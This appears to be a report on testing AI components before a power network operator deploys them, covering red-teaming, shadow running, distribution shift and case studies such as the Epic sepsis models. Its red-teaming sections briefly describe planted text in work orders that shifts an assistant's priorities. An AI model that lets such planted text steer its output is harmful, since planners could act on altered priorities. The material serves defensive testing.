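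Even Feffer and colleagues, who criticise red-teaming, acknowledge that all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The main disagreement is about what happens after an exercise. The critics are right that an exercise serves no practical purpose, however good the attackers are, if it can't lead to a refusal, a fix or a restriction. The operator can prevent this by specifying in the contract what each level of severity triggers.

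### People and programs

At an illustrative $200 an hour, the operator's 320-hour exercise would cost $64,000. Automated red-teaming is much cheaper. In a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), software from the red-teaming company Dreadnode ran 674 attacks in 7,727 trials within about three hours. A person only described the goals and reviewed the results.

Attacks that use programs also seem to succeed more often. In Mulla and colleagues' data from Crucible, users who automated at least part of their work on a task solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. But users turned to automation in only about one case in 20, and those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, which created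 Crucible. When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation, partly because people don't write programs for tasks they can finish quickly by hand.

Nasr and colleagues caution against comparing the success rates of people and programs. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, while a program can make far more attempts at a much lower cost per attempt. A more useful comparison for a buyer is how many different serious flaws each approach finds for the same money.

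Programs can also miss known flaws. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 automated runs against a target with a known weakness. The most reliable AI attacker fully exploited it in 85% of its runs, so a single run had a 15% chance of missing it or only partly exploiting it. The paper estimates that a run costs about the same as one with a similar tool, which is 30 to 60 cents, so a buyer could afford 100 runs and calculate a confidence interval. But repeated runs don't help find flaws the program isn't looking for. For example, it won't check for a missing safety note if nobody has told it that safety notes matter.

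*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that manual testing is slow and inconsistent and can overlook whole lines of attack. It favours combining people with automation. Microsoft's team does this, using software to generate and vary attacks while people choose the targets and judge specialist answers. The operator's testers could look for promising approaches during the day, then run a program overnight to try thousands of variations. In the morning, a planner would read the drafts the program had marked as harmful and a sample of the rest.

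### Using the findings

One successful attack proves that the version under test can fail, even if the attack is contrived or works only 2% of the time. A vendor may raise those objections, and they affect how severe the flaw is, but an attacker can keep trying.

The operator can also respond by giving the assistant less to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted text can produce any output. If the vendor can't stop planted text from changing priorities, the operator can have the planners set the priorities and let the assistant draft the rest.

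The operator should then turn each successful attack into a regression test, which is repeated after a change to see whether anything has got worse. The operator needs to save the planted text, where it was, what it was meant to achieve, and how often it worked. The vendor has to see an attack to fix it, so the red team should write several versions of each, and the operator should withhold some of them from the vendor.

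If the team finds nothing, the operator should record which outcomes the team tried to cause, what access it had, and how many hours and attempts it spent. The operator can reasonably prefer this product to one that failed the same exercise, but it shouldn't remove any safeguards because of a clean result. The planners should still read every draft, and the assistant still shouldn't be able to send email.

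## Where to run the tests: from isolated systems to live shadow running

A test on a live system can do damage. If the red team's planted work orders reach the operator's real queue, a crew may drive out to a job that doesn't exist. The operator should therefore start on systems where mistakes do no harm, and move the component closer to live use as it passes its tests.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) sets out the order in which infrastructure operators should test AI components. Tests begin on infrastructure built for testing, where simple, unrealistic set-ups can be tested repeatedly and quickly. Later tests use more realistic systems, including real hardware, that are still separate from production. The component goes into production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere, and operators then test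 it further there. The agencies don't define "sufficient", so operators have to decide what results a component needs before it moves to each stage. They don't mention shadow running either, but it is a sensible first test in production.

How many stages a component needs depends on what it can do. The image model and the assistant work in the business systems, so they can skip most of the hardware tests. The hypothetical switching component needs all of them because it decides by itself whether to switch a line back on after a fault.

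No test result would qualify a language model for that switching job. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against using language models for OT safety decisions because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false data. They also advise limiting any AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

### Replaying recorded data on an isolated system

In a replay, testers install the component on a computer with no path to live systems and feed it recorded inputs. They should run the hidden test set at this stage. Replay also exposes practical problems that don't show up in a score, such as files the component can't open or a memory fault that stops it after three days.

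It also shows whether the component can keep up with the workload. After a storm, the operator might collect 20,000 photographs in two days. The image model would need about 33 hours to process them at six seconds each, but at 12 seconds each it would need about 67 hours and fall behind.

Testers should log every outside connection the component attempts. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some devices with built-in AI may need the internet to work, and that a vendor may not disclose functions that connect to outside systems. If the assistant runs only on the vendor's servers, the operator can't isolate it completely, but can still use a separate test account and a copy of the work-order system with no link to the real queue.

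The agencies also tell operators to avoid exposing production data in test environments, but replay depends on real records. The operator can protect the test system as strictly as the live one and replace names and phone numbers. If it also disguises circuit names, it must do so consistently, or the correct answers will change.

Replay works well for measuring the image model's accuracy, because the photographs don't depend on what the model flags. It works less well for a component whose actions affect what happens next. Suppose staff left a line off for 40 minutes after a recorded fault, but the switching component would have turned it back on after two seconds. The recording can't show what would have happened after that.

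The image model can move to the next stage once it meets the acceptance thresholds on the hidden set, keeps up with the storm workload and makes no network connection that the vendor can't explain. The same criteria work for the assistant, with the workload of a busy Monday morning instead of a storm.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator calculates how equipment would respond to the component's decisions, so testers can cause thousands of faults they would never risk on a real network. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtualised controllers, software versions of the devices that operate equipment, speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. Testers could simulate the assistant's work by running it in a copy of the work-order software with invented crews and jobs, to see whether a wrong priority delays a repair or whether a later check catches it.

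But a simulator produces only the disturbances its builders put in. A conductor lying on dry ground may draw so little current that the fault is hard to detect, and switching the line back on could kill someone. Suppose the switching component faces 50 faults a year in service, one of them is like this, and the simulator includes none. The component could make 300,000 simulated decisions without a dangerous error, then make one a year in service.

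A blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996 showed grid engineers that a standard simulation model could miss a serious failure. Power swings, roughly one every four seconds, grew until the grid broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the north-western US grid, later reran the event on the standard planning model, and the simulated swings died away. To reproduce the real ones, they had to correct several parts of the model, including how it represented power-plant controls and customers' loads. The blackout didn't involve AI, but anyone who had tested an AI component on the uncorrected model would have had no warning of those swings.

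An operator can check its simulator against recorded events before relying on it:

1. It sets aside some recorded faults, say 40, that the builders didn't use to tune the simulator.
2. It enters the starting conditions and the fault, then compares the simulated currents, voltages and timings with the recording. It fixes the permitted difference in advance.
3. It runs the component on both the recording and the simulated version. If the decisions differ, the simulator is probably leaving out something that affects the component.
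4. It goes through ten years of fault logs and lists the kinds of event that the simulator can't produce.

A simulator that matches 36 of the 40 faults is still useless for testing ice storms if the other four all happened during ice storms. The operator then has to test those cases another way or keep the component switched off in that weather. Even a perfect match with past events gives little assurance about a kind of event the network has never had, so testers should add some disturbances by hand, such as late messages and sensors stuck on one reading.

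The switching component can move to the next stage of testing when it has made no dangerous decision in as many runs as its error limit requires. A run should count only if the simulator properly reproduces that kind of event.

### Real controllers with simulated equipment

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real controller, running the same software version as those in the substations, to a computer that generates the signals of a power line. The controller operates as it would on site without putting a real line at risk.

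This can uncover mismatches that a software-only test would miss. A real controller may reject a command that its virtual version accepted, or restart when two messages arrive together. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that older OT equipment often lacks standard data formats, and that AI may not meet the strict timing OT requires. A laboratory test still won't reproduce corroded contacts, a weak radio signal at a remote substation or the behaviour of a tired control-room engineer.

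An average response time doesn't show how often answers come too late. Suppose the controller waits half a second for the AI component's answer, then applies a conventional rule. If one answer in 100 is late, the controller would fall back on the rule about once every two years at 50 decisions a year. But storms cause many faults at once, and the component may be slowest then. Testers should send it 30 faults in a minute and record the slowest answer.

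Testers can skip the controller tests for the image model and the assistant if neither can send anything into the OT network, but they should first confirm this by trying to send something from each. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI has no persistent access to that network.

The switching component passes this stage only if it answers within the time limit under the heaviest realistic load and the controller applies its conventional rule every time an answer is late or missing.

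### Faults to cause on purpose

Before the assembled system goes near live work, testers should break parts of it and see what happens. For the operator's two components, the tests might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| What testers do | The image model passes if | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Send a peak load | It processes 20,000 photographs in 48 hours | 95% of drafts arrive within a minute while 30 planners use it |
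| Cut the connection for a day | Every photograph ends up either processed once or on a list of unprocessed ones | No work order disappears or produces two requests |
| Supply bad data | It sets aside black frames and photographs without a location | It reports that the equipment register is offline and doesn't guess the circuit |
| Overload the staff | Engineers confirm at least 95% of the correct flags | Planners notice at least 95% of missing safety notes |
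| Switch it off without warning | Engineers are inspecting by hand within one working day | Planners are writing requests by hand within an hour |

If the connection drops halfway through an upload, the engineers see no flags for the rest of the line and may assume that it's healthy. The screen should therefore show how many photographs the model has processed.

Bad data can also make a correct answer useless. If a drone's recorded location is off by one tower, the model flags real damage but the crew climbs the wrong tower and finds nothing. Testers can shift the locations on 100 photographs and check whether the software detects the mismatch with the flight plan. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature or voltage readings or what they can see and hear. For an insulator, a second photograph from another angle would be enough.

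The agencies list alarm errors as a risk because these errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. Suppose 3% of the 20,000 storm photographs show damage. At a 95% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, the model would flag 570 photographs correctly and 388 wrongly. Two engineers who spend three minutes on each flagged photograph can review 320 a day, so they would need about three days to review them all. The operator can rehearse this review with old photographs and compare how much real damage the engineers dismiss in the first hour with how much they dismiss in the last.

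Reversion means going back to manual work or conventional automation. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to have a way to do this and thresholds that trigger it. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills that reversion requires. Inspecting 3,850 photographs a week by hand, at a minute each, takes about 64 hours. If the operator has moved its inspectors to other jobs, it has a documented fallback that it can't carry out, and an unannounced drill would reveal this.

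The drill should include switching the component back on. Old commands should expire. Otherwise, a command to close a line could get stuck in a queue during an outage and go through ten minutes later, when a crew may already be working on that line.

### Shadow running on live inputs

Once the system withstands these faults, the operator can connect it to live inputs while withholding its outputs from anyone who might act on them. This shadow running shows how the component handles current photographs and work orders, including kinds missing from the archive, such as images from a new camera or a contractor's new form.

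The connection should be read-only, so the assistant can't put a draft into the real queue. The operator should also log the component's actions under an identity of its own, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise. Investigators can then tell whether a program or a planner changed a priority.

The engineers go on inspecting every photograph without seeing the model's flags. In 13 weeks, the model would process about 50,000 photographs, of which about 500 would show damage. Suppose the engineers find 450 of these, the model finds 475, and 437 are on both lists. If the two make their mistakes independently, a standard formula estimates the total:

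estimated total = (found by engineers × found by model) / found by both

The result is 450 × 475 / 437, or about 489. That is only one more than the 488 photographs on at least one list, but 12 damaged insulators are on neither. The estimate is too low because blurred photographs are hard for both people and models. A random check of 5,000 unflagged photographs would find only about one of the 12, so the engineers should concentrate on blurred photographs and those the model nearly flagged.

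Planners write requests as usual while the assistant drafts its own versions, which the planners don't see, and someone compares the two afterwards. If 40 work orders a week contain a safety note, the operator needs about seven and a half weeks to collect 299. If the assistant keeps the note in all 299, the operator can be 95% confident that it drops fewer than 1% of notes from orders like these. At ten minutes a draft, the comparison takes about 50 hours.

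Shadow running can't show how people will treat the outputs, because nobody acts on them. Planners may start approving drafts without reading them once the drafts are usually right. A thirteen-week shadow run in summer also includes no photographs of ice, and an attacker has little reason to target a component that nobody uses yet.

The operator can end shadow running when both components have met their thresholds on live inputs and someone has explained every case where a component seriously disagreed with the staff. If the operator changes the model or its settings during the trial, it should start counting again from zero.

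### Limited live use with a fallback

Live use should start where mistakes matter least and the component has performed best. For the image model, this is the inland glass insulators photographed by drone, where it caught 99% of the damage in the operator's own tests. These lines produce about 10,000 photographs a month, of which about 75 show damage. Crews now act on the model's flags, but engineers still inspect every photograph as a check.

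The operator also needs a rule for stopping, such as going back to manual inspection if the model misses four or more damaged insulators in a month. A model that still misses 1% of them would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than one month in 100, while a model whose miss rate had risen to 8% would trigger it in about 86% of months.

For the assistant, the operator needs to test whether the planners' check works. A supervisor can slip 50 drafts without their safety notes into a month's work, and hold back any that the planners approve so that no crew receives them. If the planners approve 20 of the 50, the safeguard the operator relies on has missed 40% of them. The operator could then add an automatic check for the notes or give the planners fewer drafts per day.

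CISA and ASD's ACSC also want operators to include the AI system's failure states, and ways to bypass or replace it, in their safety and incident procedures. Night-shift staff need to know who may switch off the AI system without asking a manager.

The operator can add another group of lines once it has gone perhaps three months without triggering the stopping rule and has completed a successful reversion drill. It shouldn't assume that a good record on inland glass carries over to the coast.

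### What public test facilities offer

Sharing a facility could spare buyers some of this work. US federal agencies share USAi, a platform for trying language models before buying them, which GSA launched in August 2025 as a free service. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

Before offering a model, GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has it red-teamed, according to FedScoop. Agencies can also use the USAi team's tests and benchmarks, which GSA's *Console* page describes as covering performance, accuracy and safety. They can rerun evaluations as often as they like to see whether a model has got worse.

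FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) quotes a GSA official as saying that GSA takes care of the "boring work" of buying and testing so that others can start quickly. This avoids duplicate work when 20 agencies want the same model. But each agency still has to test the model with its own software and staff, and may be tempted to skip that step. Private network operators can't use USAi.

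GSA has published little about the results. Its chief AI officer said in February that "we owe the public some transparency" and promised a report on the first six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). The report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, to improve these evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA also plans checklists that other agencies could use and hands-on tests in real federal work. Those would be useful to private buyers too. So far, the two bodies appear to have published only the announcements.

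NIST's testbed programme, AITE, has at least published some scores. It opened its evaluation period in August 2026. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of one unnamed open model:

| Task | Trials | Score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the state of a quantum dot, a tiny electronic device, from an image | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
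| Checking whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Spotting a public safety event in three video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

On the genetics task, the model did worse than a coin toss, which would average 0.5. The scores mainly show that the system works, since a buyer can't compare bidders using one anonymous model. NIST's *FAQs* page also cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

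None of the tasks concerns power networks, but the video test resembles the insulator problem, since both take images and return a yes or no. The operator could offer NIST its photographs as a new test, and NIST would protect them as controlled unclassified information. However, NIST will accept very few new tests in this phase. Even if it accepted this one, the result would replace only the replay of recorded photographs, and the operator would still have to pull out the cable and run the drills itself.

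## Why results on the test set may not carry over to service

The operator measured the image model's 95% catch rate on photographs of certain lines, taken with certain cameras and in certain weather. If the operator later buys new cameras or takes over a neighbouring operator's lines, the rate can drop even though the model hasn't changed. Whether the operator can predict the drop depends on what has changed.

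### Three kinds of shift

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Results that no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The right answer for any given photograph | A new camera or region | Catch rate and false-alarm rate |
| The base rate | How damaged and sound insulators look | A programme that replaces old insulators | Share of flags that are right |
| The right answer | The photographs | Engineers redefine damage | Potentially all of them |

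Statisticians call these covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

A change in the base rate is the easiest to handle. If a replacement programme halves the share of photographs that show damage, to 0.5%, the model's error rates stay the same, and the formula given earlier predicts that about one flag in five will be right, down from one in three.

A change in what counts as the right answer is easy to overlook because the inputs look the same. Suppose an investigation traces a fire to a small chip in an insulator, and the engineers decide to count such chips as damage. That adds 200 damaged insulators a year, and the model flags only 80 of them because chips were labeled harmless in its training examples. The catch rate falls to 90%, and misses rise from 100 to 220 a year. A test set with the old labels would still show 95%. The assistant has the same problem if the operator redefines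 "urgent" but its drafts still follow the old rule.

Real events often combine these changes. A storm breaks insulators and also brings fog and wet lenses.

### Predicting the miss rate on a new mix

If the operator has measured the catch rate separately for each group of photographs, it can estimate the rate for a new mix of the same groups:

catch rate on the new mix = sum over all groups of (w × c)

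Here c is the share of damage caught in a group, and w is that group's share of all damage in the new mix. Suppose the operator takes over a coastal network that adds 40,000 photographs a year, 800 of them showing damage. With the group results from the hidden test set, the calculation goes like this:

| Group | Damaged before | Damaged after | Share caught | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
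| Glass, inland, drone | 900 | 900 | 99% | 9 | 9 |
| Ceramic, inland, drone | 500 | 500 | 97% | 15 | 15 |
| Coastal lines, drone | 400 | 1,200 | 85% | 60 | 180 |
| Any line, hand-held camera | 200 | 200 | 92% | 16 | 16 |
| All | 2,000 | 2,800 | 95% before, 92.1% after | 100 | 220 |

The miss rate rises from 5% to 7.9%, and the operator can calculate this before it signs for the new lines. To predict false alarms, it would use each group's share of the sound insulators instead.

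The reweighted estimate depends heavily on the results for the groups whose share grows. If the 85% for coastal lines came from 59 damaged insulators, it has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Coastal lines now account for 43% of the damage, so this alone gives the overall rate a margin of about four points. Reweighting also assumes that the 85% holds on the new coast, which may have more salt on the insulators or a make of insulator that the operator has never used.

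Test results can't predict the catch rate under a condition that nobody has tested. Suppose a new camera will take a quarter of the photographs of damage, spread evenly over the groups in the test set. The model catches 95% of the damage in the other three quarters and an unknown share in the new camera's photographs, so the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 71% to 96%. To narrow that range, the operator has to fly the new camera past insulators known to be damaged, perhaps 100 of them, before switching to it. If the model catches 80, the overall rate will be about 91%.

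### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two models can also have the same test score and react differently to a new camera. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Training usually starts from random numbers, so repeating it with new ones produces a different model, and the ordinary test may not reveal the difference.

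They trained 50 copies of the image model ResNet-50 that differed only in their random start. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, by repeating the last stage of its training. Then they tested all the copies on ordinary and heavily altered photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
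| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. If those scores follow a normal curve, about one copy in six would get less than 17.3% of the pixelated images right, and another one in six would get more than 22.1% right. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered images. The larger model scored higher on every test, but its copies also varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

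D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The copies' results varied more on this camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera didn't easily explain the difference. Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed on the new one.

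If the insulator model's vendor retrains it on the same photographs and gets the same 95%, the new version may still be worse in fog. The operator has to repeat its fog and camera tests on the exact version it will install. Because copies vary, it can also ask the vendor to train ten and deliver the one that does best in difficult conditions. That copy then needs a fresh test, as does any version chosen from many.

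Repeated training doesn't help if the data contains a misleading clue, because every copy of the model is likely to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. If the operator's crews tie tags to towers awaiting repair, the insulator model could learn to detect the tags. A tester can edit the tags out of 50 photographs of damage and check whether the model still flags the damage.

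### The first Epic sepsis model

A model used in American hospitals learned a clue of this kind. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released it in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers at a hospital system that used Epic's sepsis prediction model checked its results for 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, but the researchers measured 63%. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 50%.

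The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already started timely treatment for many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of those it caught had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The gap arose largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and ignored scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that wasn't useful to hospitals or patients. Jercich reported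 in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system, the model was less accurate with only earlier data. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives an accuracy of 87% for predictions from the whole stay, 62% with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

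The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Buyers could have discovered all of this by testing the model on their own records, with a clinically useful definition of sepsis and only the data available before treatment.

### Weapons scanners in schools and the subway

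Evolv Technologies sells AI weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of falsely advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. After school officials increased the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Few stadium visitors carry binders, so a false-alarm rate measured at a stadium would be a poor guide for a school.

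The proposed settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or test results. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The BBC reported that Evolv didn't admit wrongdoing.

New York's police tried Evolv scanners in the subway for 30 days in the same year. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans at 20 stations, with 118 false alarms (4.29%) and no guns found. The scanners found 12 knives, according to City Limits. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct.

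These counts don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. To find out, the police would have needed to send officers through with test weapons. The police also didn't publish how many riders refused a scan or how many officers the scanners needed, so another city couldn't work out the cost of doing the same.

### A language model that did worse with real users

A component's users are part of its operating conditions, so a test that leaves them out can give badly wrong results. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial in which people used language models to work out what illness a patient might have.

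| Test | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Complete case descriptions written by doctors | 95% |
| Single descriptions written by patients | 83% |
| Conversations of several turns | 64% |
| Real users drawing their own conclusions | 34% |

In a study by Raman and colleagues, real users did no better with a language model than people who had none. Performance dropped 61 points from testing to real use. Better test inputs could have revealed the first 31 points of that drop, but the remaining 30 appeared only when people had to act on the answers. The researchers warn that the size of each part depends on the order in which they changed the conditions, and that other uses may give different numbers.

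In one trial, health workers preferred patient notes written with a language model's help, but the model didn't improve their decisions about which patients to test. The network operator's planners might likewise enjoy using the assistant without sending out better maintenance requests. The operator should therefore score both the assistant's first draft and the request that the planner finally approves.

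### When test results did carry over

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, did much better than its first. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The first model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and more than 100 organisations were still using it as of August 2025.

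Each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, but to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff could already see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though the rate of sepsis didn't change after the model went live.

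Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston, ran the same model without adjusting it locally or showing staff its scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 in 31,951 hospital stays, which again matches Epic's figure. They used the usual method of counting each patient once, at their highest score in the relevant period. When they judged every prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the usual method. The second method is closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts experiences, so a buyer should ask which method the vendor used.

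The most relevant case for the operator comes from an Indian electricity company. Masabathula, Vanapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure*, describe a system that checks photographs for leaning poles, trees too close to the line and other hazards. The tree check had these results:

| | Validation images | Photographs from service |
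|---|---|---|
| Share showing a risk | About 46% | 20% |
| Risks missed | 21.8% | 6.6% |
| Safe scenes wrongly flagged | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Share of flags that were right | 85.6% | 73.3% |

The model made fewer errors of both kinds in service, but a smaller share of its flags were right because risks were less common. (The 46% is calculated from the other validation figures.) If risks had been as common as in the validation images, about 90% of the flags would have been right.

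The drop in missed risks is so large that some of it may not be real. Field staff supplied most of the correct answers for the service photographs, and if they missed some of the same trees as the model, the model would look better than it was. Most of the researchers work for the company. The pilot identified 1,222 defects of all kinds, but the company had recorded repairs to only 84 by the end of the study, and its records don't show that power cuts became rarer as a result.

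In these cases the developers and the people checking them agreed on what counted as a correct answer. The Indian company also controlled the inputs by requiring staff to photograph poles head-on from a set distance and using the app to correct the phone's tilt. At the four American health systems, the model had been adjusted to local patients. A few cases can't prove that these measures made the difference, but a buyer can copy all of them.

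### Holding out whole regions and seasons

Vendors of models for inspecting power-line insulators often can't offer strong evidence of how well the models will work in new places. According to *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), published results are often based on private datasets with few labelled defects. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) notes that researchers in power-line inspection report accuracy on their own splits of the data, which makes results hard to compare.

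If the vendor will train or adjust its model on the operator's photographs, the operator can ask the vendor to leave out those from one region, then test the model on them. Repeating this for each of five regions might give catch rates of 95%, 94%, 93%, 93% and 78%. The average is 91%, but the 78% is more worrying because the next region the operator takes over could be like that one. The operator should find out what is different there, perhaps an old make of insulator, and check where else on the network that make is used.

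The number of regions tested matters more than the number of photographs when predicting how the component will do in a new region. Even if it had passed in all five regions, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a vendor's earlier products would put its chance of failing in a sixth at one in seven, however many photographs came from each region.

Test results may also not carry over from one season to another. If acceptance falls in August, the operator can test the model on photographs from the previous winter, provided the vendor hasn't trained it on them. The operator should still treat the winter results as provisional until the component has operated through a winter, preferably during shadow running.

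### Stating where the acceptance is valid

The acceptance certificate should list the conditions that the tests covered and what staff must do outside them. For the operator, the list might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

| Condition | The acceptance covers | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The three models in the test | Engineers inspect every photograph until the new camera passes |
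| Region | The five present regions | The same, until the new region passes |
| Season | March to November | Engineers also inspect all winter photographs |
| Base rate | Damage in 0.5% to 3% of photographs | The operator recalculates the engineers' workload |
| Definition of damage | The current labelling guide | The operator relabels the test set and runs it again |
| Work orders | English, up to three pages, on the current form | A planner writes the request |

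Raman and colleagues propose a similar document, a BenchmarkCard, in which a test's designers state its assumptions, such as who wrote the examples and whether a person makes the final decision. The buyer then notes which assumptions hold in its own case. For the assistant, the operator might notice that the test used complete work orders, while a fifth of the real ones lack a tower number.

A program can enforce much of this list without AI. It can read the camera model, date and location from the image file and send anything outside the list to an engineer. For work orders, it can check the form's version and length.

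### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some changes don't appear in a file's data, such as a dirty lens or a kind of insulator that the equipment register doesn't list. Vendors may offer a detector for these changes, usually called out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores each input, for instance by how unsure the model is or how far the input lies from the training examples, and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the detector's two kinds of error, flagging a familiar input and missing an unfamiliar one. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one.

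*RankOOD* (2025) reports that a standard method based on the model's own confidence reached about 80% for unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, on a common test with small pictures of 100 kinds of object. *MOOD* (2026) reports much worse results from 264 settings where models predict the properties of materials. Every detector that hadn't learned from labelled examples had a median AUROC within one point of 50%, the level expected from chance. That task is very different from working with photographs of insulators, but the result shows that a detector can fail almost entirely.

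*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the best published scores for detectors of unfamiliar images. Developers often tune a detector on examples of unfamiliar images and then test it on other images from the same collection, so the detector may only learn to recognise that collection. When Lee and Kang tested one kind of detector on a collection that wasn't used to tune it, its AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on small images. The 74.7% was below the 80.8% achieved by a simple score that needed no unfamiliar examples. A vendor that has tuned its detector on fog should therefore demonstrate it on something else, such as snow or a scratched lens.

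The operator has to try the candidate detectors on its own photographs, because a detector with the best average can still fail on one kind of image. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors on 17 kinds of images, and the one that did best on average failed badly on ImageNet.

Suppose 1% of the 200,000 photographs a year are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 60% of these and 5% of the rest. It would flag 11,100 photographs a year, including 1,200 unfamiliar ones, and miss the other 800 unfamiliar ones. At a minute each, engineers would spend 185 hours a year looking at the flagged photographs. That may well be worth it, as long as nobody assumes that the 188,900 unflagged photographs are all familiar.

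A detector for one known problem is easier to build and test. The Indian system has a model that only checks whether a photograph shows the pole from a suitable angle. On test images, it rejected 89% of the distorted photographs and 8% of the good ones. A field worker can retake a rejected picture on the spot, so the false alarms do little harm.

None of these detectors would register that the engineers had changed the definition of damage, because the photographs would look the same as before, so whoever changes the labelling guide has to tell the people who run the tests.

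## Updates, substituted models and hidden behaviour

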